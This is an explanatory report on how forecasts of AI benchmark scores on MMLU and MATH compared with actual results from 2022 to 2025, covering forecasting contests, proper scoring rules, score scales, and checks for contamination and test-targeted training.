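# Forecasting AI benchmark progress: why predictions have run too low, and what that means for regulation

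## What is an AI benchmark forecast, and how is it judged?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark forecast is a prediction of the state of the art, which is the best score any system will have reached on the benchmark by a given date. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The target dates were June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Other groups have since predicted some of the same scores, so we can compare what informed people expected with what happened. Many of the forecasts were underpredictions, meaning that they were lower than the scores models later reached. This matters for regulation because governments often have to write rules for a model before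 anyone knows what it can do.

A benchmark score is not the same as an ability, though Kearns (2026) complains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report the two as if they were synonymous. The forecasts predict scores, which have the advantage of being checkable.

### MMLU and MATH

Most of the record concerns two of Steinhardt's four benchmarks. One is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 in every subject. Each question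 has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%.

Expert accuracy on the exam is estimated at 89.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a human test-taker at the 95th percentile where they could find one (about 87% for the medical exam) and made an "educated guess" where they could not. No panel of experts sat the whole exam, so the figure is only a rough reference point for forecasters.

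Testers usually run MMLU with few-shot prompting, which means that they place up to five solved examples before the question and let the model continue the pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, stress that the examples appear only in the input and don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The model then assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% this way. Three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

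*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The model writes its own final answer in a marked box instead of choosing from options. A program checks whether the answer exactly matches the correct one, ignoring differences in form such as 0.5 and 1/2. There is no partial credit, and blind guessing scores almost nothing. The first language models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

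The human scores on MATH are rough. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator, so each problem was worth five percentage points. Scores ranged from 40%, for a student who disliked mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scores are much more precise because they are based on thousands of questions. Luck in the choice of questions typically shifts them by less than one point, which is too little to explain a forecast that misses by ten.

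### What a forecaster supplies

*Why Care About Forecasting?*, Hernandez and Ding's notes for a Berkeley class, defines forecasting as estimating the probability of a well-defined outcome by some date. On a benchmark the outcome is a number, so the forecaster gives a probability distribution, dividing 100% among the possible scores. In Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, the outcome is the "highest credibly claimed benchmark accuracy by any ML system" on June 30, 2023.

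Forecast questions need rules for what counts as "credibly claimed." On Metaculus, a forecasting website that ran the same questions, a result counted if it appeared in a paper or through a laboratory's official channels, even if the public could not use the model. It did not count if the model had trained on the test questions. Steinhardt, who had helped create both benchmarks and was forecasting them himself, also judged doubtful cases on MATH. He admitted that this was a bit awkward.

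Such rules can matter more than months of progress. The June 2023 question on MATH resolved at 69.6%. By August, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code had reached 84.3%. A commenter on Steinhardt's post, who had helped collect the human scores, objected that this result should not count because a script can try 1,000 candidate answers and find the one that works. Another participant saw nothing in the question's text to exclude it. A forecaster who had not considered whether running code was allowed could have been about 15 points too high or too low.

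Suppose a forecaster puts 10% of her probability on scores below 55%, 50% on scores below 70%, and 90% on scores below 85%. Then 55% is her 10th percentile, 70% is her median, and 85% is her 90th percentile. The range from 55% to 85% is her 80% interval, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the result will fall within it. Once the result is known, its percentile is the share of her probability that lay below it. In 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, neither of which is unusual. A result at the 99th percentile means either very bad luck or a bad forecast.

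It takes more than one question to tell whether a forecaster was unlucky or wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if, as Hernandez and Ding put it, the events she gives a 90% chance occur nine times out of ten. For numerical forecasts, results should land above her median about half the time and above her 90th percentile about a tenth of the time. If they keep landing above the 90th percentile, she is underpredicting. But benchmark forecasts come in small numbers (Steinhardt points out that he had two), and one strong new model can raise several scores in the same year, so five misses caused by one model are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

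Calibration is also not enough. Someone who spread her probability evenly between 25% and 100% in every forecast of MMLU accuracy would rarely be clearly wrong, but her forecasts would be of little use for planning. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore say that forecasters should be as sharp as possible, meaning that they should concentrate their probability as tightly as they can while staying calibrated.

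### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into points. The obvious rule gives a forecaster points equal to the probability she assigned to whatever happened. *Scoring Rules*, Zhang and Ding's notes for the same class, shows that this rule rewards her for overstating her confidence. If she believes there is a 60% chance that the state of the art will pass some threshold, and says so, she can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. She can expect 0.60 points if she says 100%, so she does best by pretending to be certain.

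Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets her highest expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. The best-known example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The two rules compare as follows for the forecaster who believes 60%.

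| Probability she states | Expected points, obvious rule | Expected points, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 60% (her belief) | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 70% | 0.54 | −0.70 |
| 90% | 0.58 | −0.98 |
| 100% | 0.60 | minus infinity |

This holds in general. If she believes the probability is p and states q, her expected logarithmic score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p.

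For a whole distribution, the same rule applies to the band of scores that contains the result. A forecaster who gave that band 10% gets −2.3, and one who gave it 1% gets −4.6. The main alternative, the Brier score, uses squared differences and penalizes this kind of mistake less severely. In a question with two outcomes, on a scale where the worst possible result is −2, the same two forecasters would get −1.62 and −1.96. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, uses the Brier score. The choice matters for AI because the serious surprises have been benchmark results that forecasters thought very unlikely, and the logarithmic score gives forecasters a strong reason to keep some probability on such results.

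Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only between forecasters who faced the same questions, since some things are harder to predict than others. Scores are also harder to compare when forecasts are made at different times. Hypermind's forecasts for 2023 closed about a month after Steinhardt registered his, so its forecasters could use more information.

### Why percentage points mislead

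People usually describe a forecast's miss in percentage points, which makes large misses look small near the top of the scale. If a forecaster expects models to score 85% on an exam and they score 92.5%, she is off by only 7.5 points, but the models made half as many mistakes as she expected.

One remedy is to divide the gain by the distance that was left to 100%, which gives the share of remaining errors removed. This assumes that 100% is reachable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that scores can level off below 100% because the benchmark contains errors, as MMLU does. If 5% of a benchmark's questions had wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would score about 95%. A rise from 85% to 90% would then remove half of the avoidable errors, though dividing by the distance to 100% would give only a third.

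The bottom of the scale needs a correction too. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, notes that a score of 50% is evidence of ability if guessing yields 25%, but not if guessing yields 50%. The correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score, then divides the result by the difference between a perfect score and the guessing rate. On a four-option exam, 85% becomes (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.8. The odds are then 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A score of 92.5% becomes 0.9, with odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20. The table applies both measures to invented gains on such an exam.

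| Rise in score | Percentage points | Remaining errors removed | Gain in log-odds, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 55% | 15 | 25% | 0.98 |
| 55% to 70% | 15 | 33% | 0.81 |
| 70% to 85% | 15 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 85% to 92.5% | 7.5 | 50% | 0.81 |

In log-odds, the last 7.5 points are as large a gain as the 15 points from 55% to 70%. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the share of errors removed, because it multiplies the old and new errors by the same factor. Guessing hardly helps on MATH, so forecasters can take the log-odds of the raw score.

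No single scale is correct. Log-odds break down near the guessing rate. For example, the GPT-3 version that scored 24.9% on MMLU has a corrected score below zero, which has no logarithm. The choice of scale can also change a finding. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), the share of a benchmark gap that failed to carry over to real data is 78.5% in points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% in errors removed. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so slopes and apparent speed-ups on a chart of them may mean nothing. That seems right as a warning about charts, but it matters less for a result's percentile, which stays the same on any scale that keeps the scores in order.

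### The S-curve and training compute

The case for log-odds rests on the shape that benchmark scores tend to trace as models improve. They rise slowly while nearly all the questions are too hard, then steeply, then slowly again as few questions remain. Ho and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, write this S-curve as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets the steepness, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With α at 1, a model whose capability climbs in equal steps from two units below the difficulty to three units above it would score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The steps are equal and the gains in points are not. Solving the equation for C shows that each step adds the same amount of log-odds. So log-odds are a good unit to the extent that this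 curve is a good description, and Ho and colleagues concede that no single number really captures what a model can do.

At the top of the curve, a benchmark is saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test on which leading systems have nearly identical scores.

Much of the climb comes from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In the data Kearns plots, training compute for language models grew tenfold about every five years until 2017 and about every 1.2 years after that. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) compared models across a 100,000-fold range of compute and found that average scores on MMLU and on BIG-bench, a collection of tasks, roughly followed an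 S-curve as compute grew.

Forecasts are unreliable when benchmark scores are still low and rising slowly, as they were on MATH in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the existing trend and calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable weights) to score 40%. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹. They reasonably concluded that substantial progress would require new methods as well as bigger models. The following year, Google's Minerva scored 50% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters and several changes of method.

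## How far did MMLU and MATH scores run ahead of the forecasts?

Google published Minerva's 50.3% score on MATH just in time for the first deadline in Steinhardt's contest, June 30, 2022. Forecasters on Hypermind had expected 12.7%. They also underestimated the 2022 MMLU score, though by less, and their 2021 forecasts for later dates turned out even worse. Forecasts made in 2022, after these surprises, were mostly much closer, and some were too high.

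### The contest

Steinhardt described the contest in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, posted on his blog, Bounded Regret, on August 18, 2021. The contest had six questions, two on the geopolitics of AI and four on benchmarks: MMLU, MATH and two vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognize what is happening in a short video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can still classify small images after someone has altered them slightly to fool it. Forecasters gave a separate probability distribution for each of the four dates and could enter until the end of September.

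Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded Steinhardt's research, provided the prize money, according to Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023). Each question carried $5,000, spread over the four dates. Later dates paid more, with the six questions together paying $3,000 for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025. Between 60 and 70 people shared the money, so the average forecaster could expect about $80 per benchmark. Hypermind usually pays by a proper scoring rule, so forecasters had a financial reason to report what they believed.

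### MMLU in June 2022

On average, the forecasters predicted that the top MMLU score would reach 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. The size of the gain they predicted for 2022 depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Their prediction was about 13 points above GPT-3's few-shot score of 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on question answering, had scored 48.9%. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) also lists a score of 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with additional training, which was only about 3 points below the prediction.

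A model passed the first forecast ten weeks after entries closed. On December 8, 2021, DeepMind published Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which scored 60.0%. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) noted in *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that introduced Gopher, that this score fell between the forecasts for June 2022 and June 2023. A straight line between those two forecasts reaches 60% in mid-December 2022, a year after Gopher was published.

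DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, followed on March 29, 2022. It used the same training compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, report its MMLU score as 67.5% in their abstract and 67.6% in their table of results. The same table lists the two forecasts:

| MMLU score or forecast | Accuracy |
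|---|---|
| GPT-3, five examples | 43.9% |
| Forecast for June 2022 | 57.1% |
| Gopher, five examples | 60.0% |
| Forecast for June 2023 | 63.4% |
| Chinchilla, five examples | 67.6% |
| Estimated human experts | 89.8% |

Chinchilla beat the June 2023 MMLU forecast by about four points, 15 months early. If the forecasters' expected pace of 6.3 points a year had continued after June 2023, models would have reached Chinchilla's score in February 2024, nearly two years later than they did.

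Hoffmann and colleagues are wrong to call the 63.4% an "expert forecast." They attribute it in their caption to 73 competitive human forecasters, whom Hypermind did not select for knowledge of AI. Cotra calls them superforecasters, which also overstates their credentials, since the contest seems to have been open to anyone who signed up. The forecast therefore came from a paid crowd with some forecasting experience, and AI researchers might have predicted something different.

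The table also leaves out how uncertain the forecasters were. A forecast of 57.1% that is ten points too low can still be a good forecast if it has a wide spread. This one did not. Chinchilla's score fell outside the forecasters' 90% interval, in the far upper tail, so they had given at most 5% to a result that high. (Hypermind's entry form limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain part of this.)

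Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and passed 90% in four of them: high school government and politics, international law, sociology, and US foreign policy. It did worse in four others, including college mathematics and formal logic. Rae and colleagues had already found that Gopher scored lower than some smaller models on high school mathematics, and they thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical reasoning. A low forecast for MATH therefore still looked sensible in the spring of 2022.

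### MATH in June 2022

The best score on MATH was 6.9% in August 2021, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, a gain of 5.8 points. It actually rose 43.4 points to 50.3%, more than seven times the predicted gain. According to Cotra, the forecasters considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

The forecasters predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. A straight line between the last two forecasts reaches Minerva's score at the end of May 2025, almost three years after Minerva achieved it. Steinhardt had thought even this pace was too optimistic. Cotra quotes him as writing in 2021 that he was not sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

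The size of the 2022 miss depended heavily on the chance timing of Minerva's publication. Cotra says that Google published it on June 29, one day before the deadline, while Steinhardt says it came out on the deadline itself. The previous published record was 6.9%, although Google's paper mentions an unpublished score of about 20%. If Google had waited a week, the question would have resolved at 6.9%, and the forecast would have been almost six points too high.

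The forecasts would have been too low even if Minerva had been published in July, because its score would then have counted toward June 2023, for which the forecast was 21%. The median of 12.7% was defensible, because there was a real chance that nobody would publish a paper like Minerva in time. It was much harder to defend giving almost no probability to scores above 20%, since a single paper could add 43 points. A better forecast would have had two peaks, one near the existing record and another well above it.

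### The two vision benchmarks

The forecasters were more accurate on the two vision benchmarks. They expected 73.0% on Something Something v2, and the result was 75.3%. On adversarial CIFAR-10 they expected 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%, the only one of the four results below its forecast. Both results were some way from the middle of the forecast distributions but within the range the forecasters had considered plausible.

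Two of the four results fell outside the 90% intervals. If the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least twice about 5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052). This suggests poor calibration but doesn't prove it, and the outcomes were not fully independent, since better language models raise scores on both MMLU and MATH. The amount by which MATH exceeded its forecast is stronger evidence of poor calibration than the number of misses.

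Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that the robustness score fell short of its forecast while the other scores exceeded theirs, because robustness is a safety property. A single shortfall of 3.8 points is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it does show that the forecasts weren't too low on every benchmark.

### June 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He and his research group spent one hour on them, listing considerations, looking up data, making first estimates, then discussing and revising them.

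For MATH, Steinhardt started from the record's average rise of about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out. Another year at that speed would bring it to 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, so he guessed that MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier speed, which gives 71%. He got the same figure by adding up improvements that researchers could plausibly make. He also put a 12% chance on no significant progress. The crowd's median on Metaculus was 74%, so he raised his own median slightly, to 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%.

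His MMLU forecast began by combining the scores of two existing models. In the 19 science and mathematics subjects, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. These subjects are a third of the exam, so using Minerva for them and Chinchilla for the rest would add (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points to Chinchilla's overall score, for a total of 74.2%. No single model combined these abilities yet, but each already existed. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. Starting from 74.2%, a year at three quarters of that speed gives 85%, and a year at full speed gives 89%.

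He then allowed for the possibility that no new record-setting language model would appear within a year. By his count, six papers since the start of 2019 had introduced models with broadly record-setting performance, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. In that case, he thought, the score would probably stay between 67.5% and 74.2%. Including this possibility lowered his median to 82%, with a quarter of his probability below 77% and a quarter above 89%.

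OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI researchers had trained further on mathematics scored 69.6% on MATH. These results fell at the 66th and 41st percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. MATH scores rose by 19.3 points in the year, which was 55% of the earlier pace and close to the 60% he had guessed.

We can compare Steinhardt's forecasts directly with those of the Hypermind and Metaculus crowds, because Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* adopted Hypermind's resolution rules. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were very close to his on both benchmarks. Steinhardt later judged that the crowd had done slightly better, since it was a little more optimistic and his larger error was forecasting too low on MMLU.

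Hypermind's forecasters had updated their MATH forecast to a median of 64.1%. The actual score of 69.6% fell inside their range, and their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's, so he rated their forecast better than his own. On MMLU they again forecast too low. Their median in mid-July was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that existing models could already reach in combination. Google's Flan-PaLM passed both figures in October 2022 with 75.2%. The forecasters had expected a gain of 5 points over the year, and the actual gain was 18.9. GPT-4's score was far outside their distribution, even though their forecasts closed a month after Steinhardt had publicly said that their median looked too low.

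Later forecasts on Metaculus were too high. When *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* resolved for June 2023, the crowd's median was 76.3%, and the result was below even its lower quartile of 70.7%. The crowd had raised its forecast since the previous July, moving away from the right answer. It might have been right under different rules, because the OpenAI researchers had another method that scored about ten points higher, close to the crowd's upper quartile of 79.5%, but used training data that the question did not allow.

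On MMLU, the crowd's final median forecast was 86.6%, with quartiles of 85.6% and 87.9%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. The result was 86.4%, which was GPT-4's score. The narrow range around that score suggests that most of these forecasters already knew it and were only predicting whether anyone would beat it by the end of June, so the forecasts from July 2022 are the fairer test.

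### June 2024 and June 2025

In 2021, the forecasters expected the best MATH score to be 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025, but the record had passed both by June 2023. Their range for 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%. A separate Metaculus question, Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025. Because the record can't fall, the June 2025 forecast was at least 42.8 points too low.

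Metaculus users made far better forecasts for the same dates in July 2022. Their median MATH forecast was 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025. The 2025 forecast was too low by at least 6.8 points. The 2024 forecast is harder to judge because the record in June 2024 was somewhere between 69.6% and 94.8%.

The median forecasts for MMLU were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. The top three models in LLM Stats' *MMLU*, a table of published scores for 99 models, are all from OpenAI: o1-preview (90.8%, released in September 2024), o1 (91.8%, December 2024) and GPT-5 (92.5%, August 2025). The best score in June 2024 was therefore between GPT-4's 86.4% and o1-preview's 90.8%, so the first forecast was off by at most about three points. On the same table, the record in June 2025 was o1's 91.8%, so the second forecast was 1.2 points too high, and GPT-5 also scored below it two months later.

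The following table brings the forecasts together. A positive miss means that the result was higher than the forecast.

| Benchmark and date | Forecaster, and when | Forecast | Result | Miss in points | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 90% interval |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2021 | 63.4% | 86.4% | +23.0 | – |
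| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | Far above the distribution |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Steinhardt, July 2022 | 82% | 86.4% | +4.4 | 66th percentile |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Metaculus, final | 86.6% | 86.4% | −0.2 | Between the quartiles |
| MMLU, June 2024 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 88% | 86.4% to 90.8% | −1.6 to +2.8 | – |
| MMLU, June 2025 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 93% | 91.8% | −1.2 | Below the median |
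| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Above the 90% interval |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | 69.6% | +48.6 | – |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 | Inside the range |
| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 69.6% | −3.4 | 41st percentile |
| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | 69.6% | −4.4 | Below the median |
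| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus, final | 76.3% | 69.6% | −6.7 | Below the lower quartile |
| MATH, June 2024 | Hypermind, 2021 | 31% | At least 69.6% | At least +38.6 | – |
| MATH, June 2025 | Hypermind, 2021 | 52% | At least 94.8% | At least +42.8 | Far above the range |
| MATH, June 2025 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 88% | At least 94.8% | At least +6.8 | Above the median |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Inside the 90% interval |
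| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Inside the 90% interval |

All six 2021 forecasts for MMLU and MATH were too low, by between 10 and 49 points. About as many of the later forecasts were too high as too low. The nine rows for June 2023 are not independent, because they all depend on what GPT-4 and its mathematical variant had scored by then. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months later, Steinhardt and Metaculus would probably have looked too optimistic about MMLU, and Hypermind's 72.5% would have looked reasonably accurate.

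### The MMLU misses on other scales

The next table restates the MMLU forecast misses as error rates and as log-odds corrected for guessing. The forecast of 57.1% implied an error rate of 42.9%. Chinchilla's error rate was 32.5%, which means it made 24% fewer errors than forecast. In corrected log-odds, the forecast was −0.29 and Chinchilla's score was 0.27, a miss of 0.56.

| MMLU forecast | Forecast and result | Miss in points | Errors compared with forecast | Miss in log-odds |
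|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind 2021, for June 2022 | 57.1%, 67.5% | +10.4 | 24% fewer | +0.56 |
| Hypermind 2021, for June 2023 | 63.4%, 86.4% | +23.0 | 63% fewer | +1.46 |
| Hypermind 2022, for June 2023 | 72.5%, 86.4% | +13.9 | 51% fewer | +0.96 |
| Steinhardt 2022, for June 2023 | 82%, 86.4% | +4.4 | 24% fewer | +0.35 |
| Metaculus 2022, for June 2025 | 93%, 91.8% | −1.2 | 17% more | −0.18 |

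Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores by more in their second year than in their first. The gap grew by a third, from 10.4 points to 13.9. As a share of the errors they expected, it doubled, because GPT-4 made only half as many errors as they had forecast. They were forecasting about equally far ahead both times, and before the second forecast they had just seen how the first had turned out.

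Hypermind's first forecast is harder to compare with Steinhardt's. Steinhardt's miss was less than half as large in points, but in both cases the best model made about a quarter fewer errors than forecast. In log-odds, the relative size of the two misses falls between those comparisons, because log-odds combine the drop in errors with the rise in correct answers. The drop in errors adds 0.28 to each miss. The rise in correct answers adds another 0.28 to Hypermind's but only 0.07 to Steinhardt's, since he already expected most answers to be correct. Steinhardt's forecast was better regardless of the unit, because he gave about a one-in-three chance to a score above the actual result, while Hypermind's forecasters gave at most a one-in-twenty chance to a score above theirs.

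The misses on MATH were much larger. In log-odds of the raw scores, the 2021 forecasts were too low by 1.94 for June 2022, 2.15 for June 2023 and at least 2.82 for June 2025. In percentage points, the minimum miss for 2025 is smaller than the miss for 2023 because a score of 94.8% is close to the 100% maximum.

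## Was the rise in MMLU scores a real gain in ability?

The rise in MMLU scores was mostly a real gain in ability. A score can also rise without such a gain if a model has already seen the questions (contamination), if testers change the prompt or allow more attempts, or if developers train the model for that kind of test. These probably added several points to some MMLU scores, but that is much less than the 23 points by which Hypermind's 2021 forecast for June 2023 was too low. And when researchers wrote a new exam, stronger models kept most of their lead over weaker ones.

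### Searching for leaked questions

The simplest check for contamination is to search the training data for text from the exam. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and looked for them in GPT-4's training data. It found matches for about 0.6% of MMLU questions in a sample of 1,000. Even if GPT-4 answered all of those correctly only because it had seen them, its score of 86.4% would have been inflated by just 0.6 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, OpenAI found matches for 25% of the problems, but excluding them lowered GPT-4's score only from 67.0% to 65.6%.

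OpenAI acknowledges that its check misses questions with slightly different wording. The check also didn't cover the answers, which matter more than the questions because a model can memorize an answer only from a page that includes it. Seeing the question alone may still help. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes two web pages in the training data of Meta's Llama models. One contained an MMLU question almost word for word, along with its answer, while the other had the question but neither the options nor the answer.

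Other developers' training data contain far more of the exam. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that 24% of MMLU questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model. Several models did better on these questions than on the rest, by as much as 14.2 points for one Llama model in the humanities. An advantage of that size on 24% of the exam would add 3.4 points to the overall score. Some of the advantage may not come from memorization, because widely copied questions may also be easier.

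To test whether leaked questions inflate MMLU scores, *DataComp-LM* (2024) removed text that matched the questions from its training data and trained a model again. The score did not fall. This is good evidence that leaks had not inflated the score of that model, which has 7 billion parameters, but larger models memorize more.

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they look for signs of memorization in a model's answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question. The paper's higher figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization, is much less convincing because it includes cases in which a model filled in a missing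 word of the question, which a fluent model can often guess from context.

No detection method works reliably for all kinds of contamination, according to a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Changing the questions and retesting the models is therefore more informative.

### Rewritten and replaced questions

Reddy M and Karmakar also had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy across six models fell by 5.1 points on the reworded questions, and by 7.0 points on versions that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Results differed widely between models. On the reworded questions, Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points, while GPT-4o gained 8.9. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, which looks like a scoring fault. Without DeepSeek-R1, the average drops would be 6.9 and 7.7 points.

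*Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo did 15.7% worse on rewritten MMLU questions but was still the strongest model tested. A drop like this doesn't prove contamination, since rewriting a question can also make it harder or less clear. Checking whether stronger models keep their lead on new questions is a better test of whether progress was real.

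The best data on this come from *MMLU-CF* (2024), in which Zhao, Huang and colleagues describe a replacement exam they built at Microsoft Research. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites, selected 20,000, reworded them, shuffled the options, and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices." They keep half the questions secret for testing. Every model in the table below scored much lower on the new exam, partly because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions.

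| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 68.9% | 52.2% | 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.4% | 58.2% | 13.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 70.4% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | 14.6 |

Llama-2-70B and GPT-4-Turbo have almost the same MMLU scores as Chinchilla and GPT-4, respectively, which held the records in June 2022 and June 2023. Llama-2-70B and GPT-4-Turbo are 17.6 points apart on MMLU and 18.2 on the new exam. In log-odds corrected for guessing, the gap is 1.17 on MMLU and 0.99 on the new exam, so about 85% of it remains. If contamination had caused most of the rise, the gap would have shrunk much more. The main weakness is that Chinchilla was not tested on the new exam, and its training data may have contained fewer MMLU questions than Llama-2-70B's did.

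### Prompts and repeated attempts

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, found that the same model's MMLU score varied by 4% to 5% across 24 prompt styles. GPT-4o's published MMLU score also varies, from 87.4% in Wang and colleagues' paper to 88.0% in Zhao and colleagues' and 88.7% in Kaliaperumal (2026), *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. Differences like these could explain Steinhardt's miss of 4.4 points in 2023, but not Hypermind's misses of 13.9 and 23.0 points. GPT-3, Chinchilla and GPT-4 were all tested with five solved examples, so a change of prompt is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

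Extra attempts can make a larger difference. Kaliaperumal gave a small model 100 grade-school math problems. It solved 58 in one attempt and 62 when graded on its most common answer from four attempts. At least one of the four answers was right on 79 problems, so accepting any correct attempt would have raised the single-attempt score by 21 points. The standard MMLU procedure avoids this because it scores only the model's most likely answer letter.

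### Training aimed at the test

Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of test without using the test's own questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this from contamination and don't consider it cheating. OpenAI did it openly for MATH by including part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data.

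To see how much such preparation matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training on relevant material before testing it. Without this step, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones with the same training compute. After the extra training, the relationship between compute and score was the same for old and new models, according to a summary by the researchers' employer, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. So newer models' apparent advantage at equal compute came from better preparation for this type of test. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after the adjustment, so preparation explains only part of the rise.

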